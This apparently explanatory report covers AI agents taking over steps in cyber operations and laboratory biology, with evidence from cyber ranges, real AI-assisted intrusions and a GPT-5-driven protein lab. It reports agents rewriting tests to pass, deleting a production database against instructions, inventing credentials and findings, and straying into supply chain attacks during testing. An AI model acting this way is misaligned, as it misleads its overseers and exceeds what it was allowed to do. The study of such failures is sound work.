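# Automation of cybersecurity and biological engineering by AI agents, and the growing stakes of agent errors

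## Agents, human steps and two kinds of failure

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a computer's command line or laboratory equipment. Companies and research groups now give agents work that trained specialists used to do. In cybersecurity, which covers both attacking and defending computer networks, agents can complete entire network intrusions in tests. In biological engineering, the redesign of cells and their molecules for useful purposes, agents run entire experimental campaigns. Agents also fail, and sometimes nobody notices in time. The harm from these failures depends on how many actions agents take, how often the actions go wrong, how often somebody catches the failure, and how much damage an uncaught failure does.

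### What makes a system an agent

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to produce more text. A chatbot's text goes to a reader, who decides what to do with it, but some of an agent's text goes to other software that carries it out. The text might be a command for a server or an instruction to a robot that moves measured drops of liquid between tubes. The model then receives the result and chooses the next step. This repeats until the agent reaches the goal, asks a person for help or hits a limit its developers set.

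A fixed script also acts without anyone checking its output first, but a programmer wrote out its steps beforehand. A nightly backup, for example, copies the same folders in the same order each time. *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses the word "agent" only for systems in which the model directs the process. A system whose path is fixed in code does not qualify, even if a language model carries out some of the steps. A script tends to stop at the first thing its programmer did not foresee, while an agent tries another way to finish the task. That makes agents useful for open-ended jobs, but it also lets errors compound, because later steps build on an earlier wrong one.

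Definitions differ on how much independence an agent must have. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, define agents as systems that pursue goals "with little to no human oversight". *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, requires that the system can act without approval at every step. Taken strictly, such a condition has the odd result that a coding assistant that asks before each command becomes an agent only when its user turns the questions off. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools built for agents, takes the simpler approach of treating oversight separately. The tools determine what an agent can reach, and the way people configure the system determines how far it acts without direction.

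*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) goes further and treats an agent as a configured system of four parts: the model, the surrounding software (the "harness") that supplies tools, memory and permissions, the environment it acts on, and the person or institution that delegates the work. An agent's failure rate therefore depends on all four parts. For example, when Anthropic's developers were building a coding agent, the model kept making mistakes with file locations written relative to its current folder after moving to a different folder. The developers kept the same model but changed the tool to accept only full locations, and those mistakes stopped.

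### Two workflows

A human step is a point in a workflow where a person does the work, approves it or checks it. In cyber operations the workflow runs roughly as follows.

1. **Finding weaknesses:** searching software and settings for faults that an intruder could use.
2. **Testing them:** establishing which suspected faults are real and how serious they are.
3. **Entering and moving through a network:** getting into one machine and from there reaching others.
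4. **Detecting:** picking out signs of an intrusion from ordinary activity.
5. **Responding:** shutting the intruder out and restoring what the intrusion damaged.
6. **Patching:** correcting the fault and installing the correction on every affected machine.

Criminals break into networks, and so do testers whom the owners hire to imitate criminals. Defenders also search for weaknesses so they can patch them before anyone else finds them.

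Biological engineers work in what they call the design-build-test-learn cycle. Suppose a company wants a detergent enzyme, a protein that breaks down stains, to work in colder water.

1. **Design:** choosing which changes to the enzyme to try.
2. **Build:** making the DNA for each version and putting it into a harmless laboratory microbe, which then produces the enzyme.
3. **Test:** measuring how well each version removes stains at the lower temperature.
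4. **Learn:** comparing the measurements with what the designers expected, and using the difference to plan the next round.

An autonomous laboratory joins these steps by having software run the robotic instruments and choose the next experiment. Some checks disappear without anyone deciding to remove them. For example, a technician who fills tubes by hand may notice that one has turned cloudy, even though looking at the tubes is not a listed step.

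### In, on and out of the loop

The debate over weapons did much to shape the usual terms for a person's place in an automated process. In 2012 Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, sorted robotic weapons by whether they use force only on a human command, under an operator who can override them, or with no human input. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a law article on military AI, describes the same three positions for automated processes in general. They are also easy to apply to networks and laboratories.

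| Position | What the person does | Cyber operations | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each action | An agent proposes cutting an infected laptop off the network, and an analyst allows it | A scientist signs off each batch of enzyme designs before the robot builds it |
| On the loop | Watches and can intervene | The agent cuts laptops off by itself while an analyst follows on a screen and can reconnect them | The robot builds and tests while a scientist follows the readings and can stop the run |
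| Out of the loop | Does neither | The agent acts overnight with no analyst on duty | The laboratory chooses and starts new rounds over a weekend with nobody watching |

The label "human in the loop" means little unless it specifies the step. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics, gives the example of an air-to-air missile. The pilot is in the loop when identifying the target and deciding to launch, but out of it once the missile uses its own radar to find and intercept the target. Similarly, a manager who approves a network test is in the loop for the decision to start but may be out of the loop for the thousands of commands that follow.

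The middle position, with a human on the loop, is also the easiest to claim without meaningful supervision. Human Rights Watch counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because their supervision was too limited to make a difference. An analyst watching four hundred automatic actions scroll past would provide similarly limited supervision.

### Error, misaligned optimisation and misuse

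An office worker asks an agent to clear out old temporary files. The agent writes a script but gets a folder's name wrong, and the script deletes a folder of contracts. This is an error, meaning that the agent failed to do what it was trying to do.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to repair a program that fails one of its automatic tests, and the agent rewrites the test so that it passes no matter what the program does. The agent made no slip in reaching its target, a passing test, but the programmer wanted a working program. This is misaligned optimisation, the competent pursuit of a target that differs from what the people in charge wanted. Passing the test was a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for a working program.

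Misuse is harm that the person directing the agent intends, as when a criminal tells an agent to steal a shop's customer records and it does. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) points out that misuse presupposes a kind of alignment between what the agent does and its user's bad aims. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, likewise counts a system as misused when it worked as designed and somebody used it to cause harm. Misuse therefore does not belong in a count of agent failures, because a more reliable agent would delete fewer contracts by mistake but would also steal more records when told to.

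That leaves two kinds of failure, and one way to tell them apart is to run the same task many times. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, did this with several language models, usually with at least 30 runs per question. They split the total error into bias, the tendency to go wrong in the same way each time, and variance, the scatter between runs:

error = bias² + variance

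The researchers compare failures dominated by variance to industrial accidents, and failures dominated by bias to the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The longer the models reasoned and acted, the larger the share of error that came from variance. The tasks had clear right answers, however, and the researchers expect bias to dominate where developers specify the goal badly, as in the altered test.

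Whether a failure repeats is good but inconclusive evidence of which kind it is. An agent that reads microlitres as millilitres on every run is consistent, but it is still making an error, because it was aiming for the right volume. If an agent tampers with the test in three runs out of ten, its behaviour is inconsistent, but it had the wrong target in those three runs.

Real incidents can be harder to classify, because either kind of failure can lead to the same action. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database, the live copy that a business runs on, despite instructions forbidding it. The assistant may have lost track of the instruction or mistaken one database for another, which would make the deletion an error. It may instead have been competently pursuing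 a narrower goal, such as finishing the task, and disregarded the prohibition because it stood in the way.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) classifies harm as misalignment if it arises from something in the system or its training that the designers would not endorse, and as a mistake if it arises from facts about the outside world that the system lacked. The prohibition was in the instructions, so the deletion looks more like misalignment under this test. But that depends on a broad use of the word, which covers even a statistical bias in a program that screens loan applications. Google DeepMind also warns that its categories overlap. The deletion counts as a failure in either category, but the right fix depends on which one applies, since clearer labels on databases would help with a mix-up and do little about a wrong goal.

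### Expected harm

A simple identity connects these pieces:

**expected harm = N × p × (1 − c) × L**

- **N** is the number of consequential actions that agents take in some period, meaning actions that could do damage if they went wrong.
- **p** is the failure rate, the share of those actions that fail through error or misaligned optimisation.
- **c** is the catch rate, the share of failures that some check stops before they do harm, so 1 − c is the share that gets through.
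- **L** is the average loss from one failure that gets through.

Engineers have long treated risk as probability multiplied by severity. Rabanser and colleagues take this formula from a 1981 paper by Kaplan and Garrick and base their safety score for agents on it. The identity above also includes the number of actions and the chance of catching a failure.

A hypothetical company has an agent that makes 10,000 changes a year to its network settings. One change in a hundred is wrong, so there are 100 failures a year. Staff catch 90% of them, and the 10 that get through cost $5,000 each. The expected harm is $50,000 a year.

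Two years later the company has a better agent and gives it more to do. It makes 30,000 changes, and only one in two hundred is wrong, so there are 150 failures. Staff have less time for each change and catch 70% of the failures, so 45 get through. The agent now also works on the payment system, and the average loss has doubled to $10,000. The expected harm is $450,000, nine times what it was, even though the agent's failure rate has halved. To hold the harm at $50,000, the failure rate would have had to fall by a factor of 18. The drop in the catch rate from 90% to 70% triples the share of failures that get through.

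The identity can hide rare disasters because L is an average. Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety from their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% can look fine on average.

Multiplying the factors also assumes that failure and catching are independent, so that the same catch rate applies to every failure, whatever its cause, and does not change when the failure rate does. That may well be false. If better agents stop making obvious mistakes but still make subtle ones, reviewers will catch a smaller share of what remains, and c will fall as p improves. Evidence on what reviewers catch can test the assumption.

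### The argument that the stakes are growing

In this argument, N rises because agents take over more steps and repeat them more often, and L rises because people connect agents to systems where a wrong action does more damage. The factor c falls because people cannot check so many actions with the same care. The factor p also falls, but not fast enough to offset the other changes.

Early usage data fit some of this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions, including sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. New users let it run without approving any action in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 previous sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. So some experienced users had moved from being in the loop to being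 on the loop, and the effect on c depends on which failures a person can still stop by watching. As for L, only 0.8% of the actions in a separate sample of nearly a million looked irreversible. That sample covers one company's customers in late 2025 and early 2026, almost half of it was software engineering, and Claude classified the actions.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that accuracy had improved much more than reliability. This supports the argument about the failure rate less directly than it seems to, because by reliability they mean steady results across runs, tolerance of small changes in the task, and confidence that matches performance. An agent that failed every task every time would get a perfect score for consistent outcomes. The finding bears at least as much on c as on p, since a reviewer who cannot predict where an agent will fail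 does not know where to look. Zhu and Cai report a related gap in the research they reviewed, which has stronger evidence that agents can act on more things than that anyone can verify what the agents did.

Google DeepMind's researchers were less worried about errors in 2025. They thought it fairly implausible that a mistake by itself would lead to severe harm, with possible exceptions in military use and in research where people develop a dangerous technology without realising it. They argued that systems that face attackers already have defences, and that industries where accidents are a concern already have safety engineering. In terms of the identity, c is high where L is high. Their forecast holds only as long as people keep applying such precautions to AI systems, and in security teams and laboratories many of these precautions are steps done by a person.

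## Which steps of cyber operations agents now carry out

In tests, agents now complete most of an attack without human help. They find weaknesses, confirm them and move through a network until they control their target. In the best documented real attack, people kept more of the decisions. In defence, agents find software flaws faster than people can confirm them, but installing patches still depends mostly on people.

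### Complete attacks on test networks

Much of the public evidence on attacks comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before and after their release. To test whether agents can carry out whole attacks, it uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. Staff give an agent a goal and a starting point on the network, and the agent then works alone.

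"The Last Ones" is a cyber range that imitates a company network of about 20 machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack on it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The later version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts.

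These networks were easy targets in some respects. The agent started with a foothold inside, nobody defended the network, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. The designers had also planted weaknesses that formed a path to the final target. The results therefore do not show whether an agent could break into a network whose builders had tried to close every path.

To test AI agents, AISI built "Zero Energy", a cyber range that imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate zones for office work, administration and research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that SpecterOps, a US security company, helped build it and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, helped review its security design. The agents were told only to gain administrative control of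 the research zone, and this time AISI had not planted an attack path for them to find.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

All three models are OpenAI's. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, on a range that had taken five months to design, build and secure. Besides applying known methods, the agents that succeeded formed hypotheses about the systems they faced, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Finding a previously unknown way into a network is research that until recently was done by specialists.

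The conditions favoured the agents, partly because AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make a model refuse to help with hacking. AISI stressed in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the results do not reflect public use. In its own tests of attempts to get around such safeguards, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The public version would therefore refuse a criminal's requests much more often than the version AISI tested, though some would still get through.

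A setup error also let the agents reach protected internal services without first taking over the outward-facing machines. They still had no login credentials, but AISI treats the runs as if an intruder had already got inside. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that AISI plans to measure breaking in separately from moving around when it updates the range. For now, Zero Energy is strong evidence that agents can find weaknesses and move through a network by themselves, but weaker evidence that they can enter it from outside.

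The network also had automatic security software, but no people or AI responders who might have noticed an intruder during a 15-hour run. Separate tests of GPT-6 Astra by Irregular, a security company, suggest that their absence could matter a good deal. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 100% on individual tasks in simulated network attacks, but only 52% on tasks in avoiding detection, the skill that an active defender would test. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 51% on the detection tasks, so the newer model had barely improved. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. That is compatible with the Zero Energy result, since an error in the range's settings had opened part of the network.

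The effects of other simplifications are harder to judge. The range had no cloud services or real users, and it was smaller than most company networks, which meant fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it worked poorly in the simulation. But AISI thought that larger budgets, better supporting software or a person steering the agent could improve the results. GPT-5.6 Sol might also have succeeded with more time or different instructions. Agents may also stray from their assigned task, as GPT-6 Astra sometimes did in the independent tests that Gooding describes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

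### How quickly the tasks are getting longer

Cyber ranges take months to build, so AISI has only a few. To track progress between models, it uses the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent can complete at a given success rate. AISI tests each model on self-contained tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a single system. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. From each model's results, it calculates the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

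If the time horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

**H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)**

In November 2025 AISI estimated the doubling time d at 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. Over a year, a horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend would imply.

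The estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model from before Mythos Preview is left out, so the trend does not depend on any one of them. The measurement is much less certain at the top of the scale, because only six tasks take a human eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon for them.

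Other groups have found similar rates. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, worked with ten security professionals and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. For software engineering in general, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a research non-profit. These estimates use much the same method and could share its faults. A time horizon is also weak evidence of how an agent would perform on a defended network, where it has to keep many tasks going at once and stay hidden. It does track how much work a person can hand an agent between checks, and that amount is rising fast.

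Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, so users can remove its safeguards and avoid developers' power to monitor customers and withdraw access, as they can with closed models. AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025 the lag had been 6 to 10 months. They were also cheaper. A full-length run on a cyber range cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

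OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If open-weight models continue to trail closed models by 4 to 7 months, a comparable open-weight model would appear between March and June 2027. AISI warned against such a simple projection because its comparison does not show whether open-weight developers can repeat the jumps that closed models have made since April 2026.

### Attacks on real networks

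*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) is the most detailed account of a real operation. In September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group, which it assessed to be Chinese state-sponsored, using Claude Code against roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them.

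Anthropic estimates that the agent carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, from scouting networks to sorting stolen data. Human operators chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six decisions in each campaign. They approved the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials to go further into a network, and the final choice of what data to take. Between those decisions, the agent took thousands of actions without human involvement.

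The agent also invented some of its findings. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its claims, which Anthropic regarded as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The 80 to 90% is therefore an estimate of how much work the agent did, including work it did unreliably. Anthropic, which made the estimate, could see what passed through its own model but not necessarily what the operators did elsewhere.

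More recent attackers have also handed some of the planning to agents. The security company CrowdStrike traced four attackers who used Claude Code between May and August 2026 (Columbus, *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete*, 2026). One of them compromised at least 15 Argentine healthcare organisations, using a "Supervisor" agent to pick each task and an "Executor" agent to carry it out, though a person still picked the victims. In one network, security controls blocked the agent's first attempt, and it switched to another approach 29 seconds later. CrowdStrike could study these operations because the attackers had left their agent software exposed online, so more careful attackers may work differently.

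Even so, most intrusions may still look the same to the people who deal with them. *Nowhere, man* (2026), the security company Sophos' annual review of attackers' behaviour, concluded that AI had not greatly changed practical defence. Agents may let attackers do familiar things faster and more often, in which case familiar precautions still help.

Professional testers supervise agents more closely. SpecterOps, which helped build Zero Energy, offers testers an assistant called Sage that plans tasks and then waits for approval, as Van Tuyl explains in *Sage* (2026). It is meant for exercises that assume an intruder is already inside the network, much like the runs on AISI's range. Testers are probably more cautious because their clients' networks are in use. A wrong command that would only spoil a test on a range could stop a system that a hospital's doctors need.

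A successful attack by an agent counts as misuse, so it is not included in the failure rate p. Such attacks still affect expected harm because they pressure defenders to drop steps done by people. A security team that waits for someone to approve each response is delayed in a way that an attacker's agent is not.

### Finding faults for the defence

Defenders have an advantage in the search for weaknesses because they have authorised access to the source code. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested how much of this work software could do alone in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that ended in August 2025. The organisers planted faults in widely used open-source programs, and the finalists' systems had to find and patch them without human help.

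Together they found 54 planted faults and patched 43. They also found 18 real faults and supplied patches for 11 of them. DARPA put the average cost at $152 per task and the average time to submit a patch at 45 minutes. By the summer of 2025, agents could perform three of the defender's steps in a contest: finding a fault, confirming it and writing a patch. The contest did not include persuading the program's maintainers to accept the patch or installing it on the machines that run the program.

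The search for software faults became much larger in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company considered the model too dangerous for general release and instead gave selected companies and open-source developers access through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software first. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious faults, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Hired experts reviewed 198 of the model's reports and gave the fault the same severity rating in 89% of them.

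Some observers thought Anthropic was exaggerating. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, as recorded in Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). AISI's figures only partly support this, because Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" twice as often as GPT-5.5. The comparison is better evidence that Mythos Preview is not unique than that it lacks ability. If several models can find such faults, there will be more reports to deal with.

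In trials run by Britain's Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a joint body of the NCSC and the science ministry, civil servants met weekly to search the government's public code with AI models. Participants from nine organisations made 407 findings in a month and spent £13,000 on the models, or about £32 per finding, according to *When AI Leaves the Lab*, the centre's account. The findings included critical faults, all of which the departments fixed, and others that the departments already knew about and had protected against. The £13,000 excludes the time people spent checking and repairing the code.

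One team passed each codebase through six agents in sequence, with each agent reading and challenging the previous one's work. One agent downgraded a finding after establishing that there was a backup mechanism. A person still checked every line, confirmed that the fault was exposed, dealt with false alarms and decided what to escalate. The organisers concluded that agents produce possible findings far faster than people can validate them, and that careless use shifts the burden onto already stretched security teams.

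### The patching backlog

A software fault stays dangerous until someone fixes it on the machines that have it. A reviewer has to confirm the report, the program's maintainers have to accept or write a patch, and each organisation that uses the program has to test and install the new version. Agents have made the search for faults much faster but have not sped up these human steps as much.

When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the faults that Mythos Preview had found. This was largely because the model had found many of them only weeks before. But the search had also taken only weeks, and the model could keep finding faults at the same pace while the maintainers, many of them volunteers, worked through the first reports.

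Organisations were slow to install finished patches even before this wave of reports. Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* examined faults in the devices that connect organisations' networks to the internet. Organisations had fully fixed only about 54% of them within the year, and the median fix took 32 days. In that time, a single copy of GPT-6.2 Astra could complete about fifty consecutive runs of median length on the Zero Energy range. A range is simpler than a real company's network, but the gap between hours and weeks is too large for those simplifications to explain.

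The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, telling organisations that AI progress changes their risks. It advised them to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. An organisation that usually takes a month to patch is unlikely to manage it in hours by asking the same people to work faster. It has to let software install more patches without a person testing each one, and some of those patches will break something. Faster patching therefore reduces the harm from attackers but raises N, because software takes more consequential actions on the defender's own systems.

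### Detecting and responding

Software has long compared network activity with known signs of an intrusion and raised alerts for analysts to review. The analysts then decide which alerts deserve attention. Security companies now sell agents that sort the alerts and gather evidence about each one, but public tests of these agents are much scarcer than tests of attacking agents. AISI's ranges so far have had no active defenders, though it plans to add them.

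Companies that adopt AI for other work can make their security analysts' job harder. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026. Of these alerts, 94.1% were noise and 5.8% were genuine security risks. This is a strong case for having agents sort the alerts, but if an agent wrongly dismisses a real one, the mistake is hard to notice.

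Responding to an intrusion carries a different risk, since the defender's own action can do the damage. Software can cut a laptop that seems infected off the network, and a mistake there does little harm. Shutting down a payment system or restoring a database from an old copy affects the whole organisation, and people usually make those decisions.

### Where human guidance still helped

A person who directs AI agents could help or hinder them. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) observed both at a 24-hour contest on a university campus. Teams tried to solve 17 new security puzzles, each of which hid a piece of text that proved the solution. Of the 95 participants, 41 joined the study and could use a chat assistant that ran on three Claude models. The researchers also gave the puzzles to four agent systems, each paired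 with the same three models in turn.

The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It needed about four hours of running time and less than $100 in model fees. Since the participants had access to the same models, the difference in results came largely from how the models were used. Participants most often pasted in a whole puzzle and told the assistant to solve it, though most had expected to work with it by trial and error. Although they could reject its suggestions, they mostly passed text between the model and the computer. They typically ran a suggested command and reported the output within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions after review.

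Some participants improved the results. Those with more experience of using AI for security puzzles succeeded in 62% of their tasks with the assistant, compared with 27% for the less experienced. Participants who knew the subject contributed information the model lacked, such as a hypothesis about how the puzzle worked or an observation from an earlier attempt. One successful team told the assistant that a delay in a server's replies looked deliberate. Teams without such knowledge tended to follow a wrong idea for a long time, and an expert who examined the records saw agents working alone do the same.

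People also kept an advantage in reverse engineering puzzles, which involve working out what a finished program does without its source code. The human teams' success rate was about 10 percentage points higher than the agents'. These puzzles required long sequences of work with several tools, and the agents often lost their way. The agents did better in every other category, especially on puzzles they could solve by writing and running a short program.

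Tang and colleagues concluded that an agent should do most of the work by itself, while a person gives occasional direction and verifies the results. They inferred this from the different strengths of people and agents, so it remains a proposal. Most of the participants were undergraduates, and the models were much weaker than those that solved Zero Energy about a year later. Newer agents may need less direction in reverse engineering, but a person may still know things about an organisation that nobody has written down for the agent. The study showed most clearly that people helped by correcting the agent's direction at the right moment, and that approving every command added very little.

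### The steps by degree of automation

The table lists the steps from most to least automated. The ratings describe what agents have done in tests and reported operations, and many organisations use agents much less than this.

| Step | Degree of automation | What agents do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding weaknesses | High | Search code and networks alone, and find faults that nobody planted | Choose what to search and set the budget |
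| Moving through a network | High on ranges, supervised in professional testing | Completed Zero Energy alone from an unintended foothold | Approve actions on clients' networks; approved the main advances in the 2025 espionage campaign |
| Testing weaknesses | High on ranges, partial in government trials | Confirm faults and challenge one another's findings | Check serious findings and remove false alarms |
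| Entering from outside | Partial | Did much of the work in real attacks | Approved the break-in in the 2025 campaign |
| Writing patches | Partial | Wrote working patches in DARPA's contest | Review and accept patches for software in use |
| Detecting intrusions | Partial | Raise alerts, sort them and gather evidence | Judge unclear cases |
| Responding | Partial for small measures, low for large ones | Cut single machines off the network | Decide on shutdowns and restore damaged systems |
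| Approving and installing patches | Low to partial | Install routine updates automatically | Test important systems and schedule the change |
| Choosing targets and aims | Low | Pick the next task within an operation | Decide whom to attack or what to protect |

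## Which steps of laboratory biology agents now carry out

Agents now choose laboratory experiments, write instructions for the robots that run them, and use the results to plan the next round. The robots move most of the liquid and take most of the measurements. People still prepare the biological materials, restock and repair the machines, and confirm important results. Agents can complete a test attack on a computer network without human help, but even highly automated biology projects have depended on people working in the lab.

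### GPT-5 and the protein recipes

Ginkgo Bioworks, a US biotechnology company, runs an automated laboratory that users control through software. OpenAI and Ginkgo connected GPT-5 to this laboratory and gave the model the goal of making a protein more cheaply (Smith, Wong and colleagues, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*).

The experiments used cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins without living cells. Workers break open harmless bacteria and mix the contents with DNA that encodes the protein, salts, energy sources and other chemicals. The method is quick, but the ingredients are expensive and interact in ways that are hard to predict. The test protein glows green, so the brightness of a sample shows how much protein it contains.

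In the design step, GPT-5 wrote recipes for plastic plates with 384 small wells. Each plate could hold four copies of up to 78 mixtures, and the remaining wells held controls and reference samples. Validation software checked the layout, ingredients and volumes, and rejected designs that the robots could not run. The researchers asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as they needed, because some failed this check.

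The researchers also tried several ways of choosing among the valid designs. In the first three rounds, another language model played the head of a laboratory and scored the designs. In the next two, the researchers chose at random, and in the last they scored GPT-5's reasoning against a checklist written by human experts. Some good mixtures came from designs the AI reviewer had scored high and others from designs it had scored low, and costs kept falling when the researchers chose at random. The software check mattered, but there is little evidence that the AI reviewer helped.

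For the build and test steps, Ginkgo's software turned each design into instructions for the robots. The robots dispensed the ingredients, kept the plates warm, usually for 20 hours, and measured the glow. In the learn step, GPT-5 received the measurements, wrote notes on what seemed to work and designed the next plates. The team ran this cycle six times.

| Round | Plates | What was new |
|---|---|---|
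| 1 | 146 | GPT-5 relied on knowledge from its training, without example recipes |
| 2 | 32 | GPT-5 used the results of the first round |
| 3 | 64 | People began adding ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | GPT-5 had a computer, web access, a rival group's paper and more detailed data, and people supplied better DNA and cell extract |
| 5 | 62 | The approach stayed much the same |
| 6 | 128 | The researchers selected designs with the experts' checklist |

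The six rounds add up to 480 plates and about 29,500 different mixtures. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) attributes 580 plates and more than 36,000 mixtures to the six rounds, but Smith and colleagues give those figures for the whole six-month project. After the runs, the researchers found basic design flaws in only two of the 480.

The best mixture made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best published recipe. Michael Jewett, whose laboratory at Stanford University developed the earlier recipe, called the new result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

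### What people contributed

Smith and colleagues describe human intervention as mostly preparing, loading and unloading materials. That is a fair description of an ordinary day in the project, but people did much more over the six months:

- They chose the protein, the measure of success and the limits within which GPT-5 could vary the recipe.
- They wrote all the protocols that told the robots how to carry out an experiment. GPT-5 only specified what went into each well.
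- They made the cell extract and reference samples, prepared the other ingredients, and loaded and unloaded the machines. Six people provided remote monitoring.
- They reformulated some ingredients after GPT-5's notes pointed out that copies of the same mixture gave very different readings. The variation had exceeded 40% on early plates, and the median fell to 17%.
- They bought new ingredients that GPT-5 had proposed. Several ended up in the best mixtures, but most of the enzymes it wanted were not for sale.
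- They changed the DNA template and improved the cell extract after the third round.
- They retested promising mixtures by hand in small tubes, which is where the $422 figure comes from.

Results jumped in the fourth round, when GPT-5 received its new tools, the rival group's paper, and better DNA and cell extract all at once, so any of these changes could have raised the yield. To separate their effects, the team would have to rerun earlier recipes with the new materials, or give the new materials to GPT-5 without the new tools. OpenAI's summary of the gain mentions the computer, web browser and papers but not the better materials, though it lists "protocol improvements" among the work that needed human oversight.

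The costs point the same way. The cost of a gram depends on how much the mixture costs and how much protein it makes:

**cost per gram = cost per litre of mixture ÷ grams of protein per litre**

The published recipe cost $1,676 per litre and made 2.4 grams of protein per litre. The new one made 3.04 grams per litre at $422 per gram, so it must have cost about $1,283 per litre. The new recipe was 23% cheaper per litre and made 27% more protein.

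Most of the $393 saved per litre must have come from using less cell extract and DNA, because all the other ingredients together cost only about $144 per litre in the published recipe. The best new mixtures contained 25% cell extract instead of 30%, and about 40% less DNA. But these lower amounts were the standard setting in Ginkgo's workflow, and the robots added the same amounts to each well. People therefore seem to have made the choice behind much of the saving per litre, although GPT-5 still had to find a mixture that worked well with less of both.

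The team also took the $698 figure from published work rather than running the old recipe alongside its own, so differences between the two laboratories could account for part of the gap. The study did not compare GPT-5 with a conventional optimisation program or a team of biologists with the same robots and number of plates. It therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from GPT-5 and how much from testing so many mixtures.

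There is better evidence that GPT-5 had useful ideas, because it suggested several of the cheap ingredients critical to the rival group's recipe before it saw that group's paper. It is less clear how widely the final recipes apply. When the researchers tried one of the best mixtures on twelve other proteins, a sensitive test detected nine, and only six had a high enough yield to show up in a standard laboratory test.

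### Agents that write the robots' instructions

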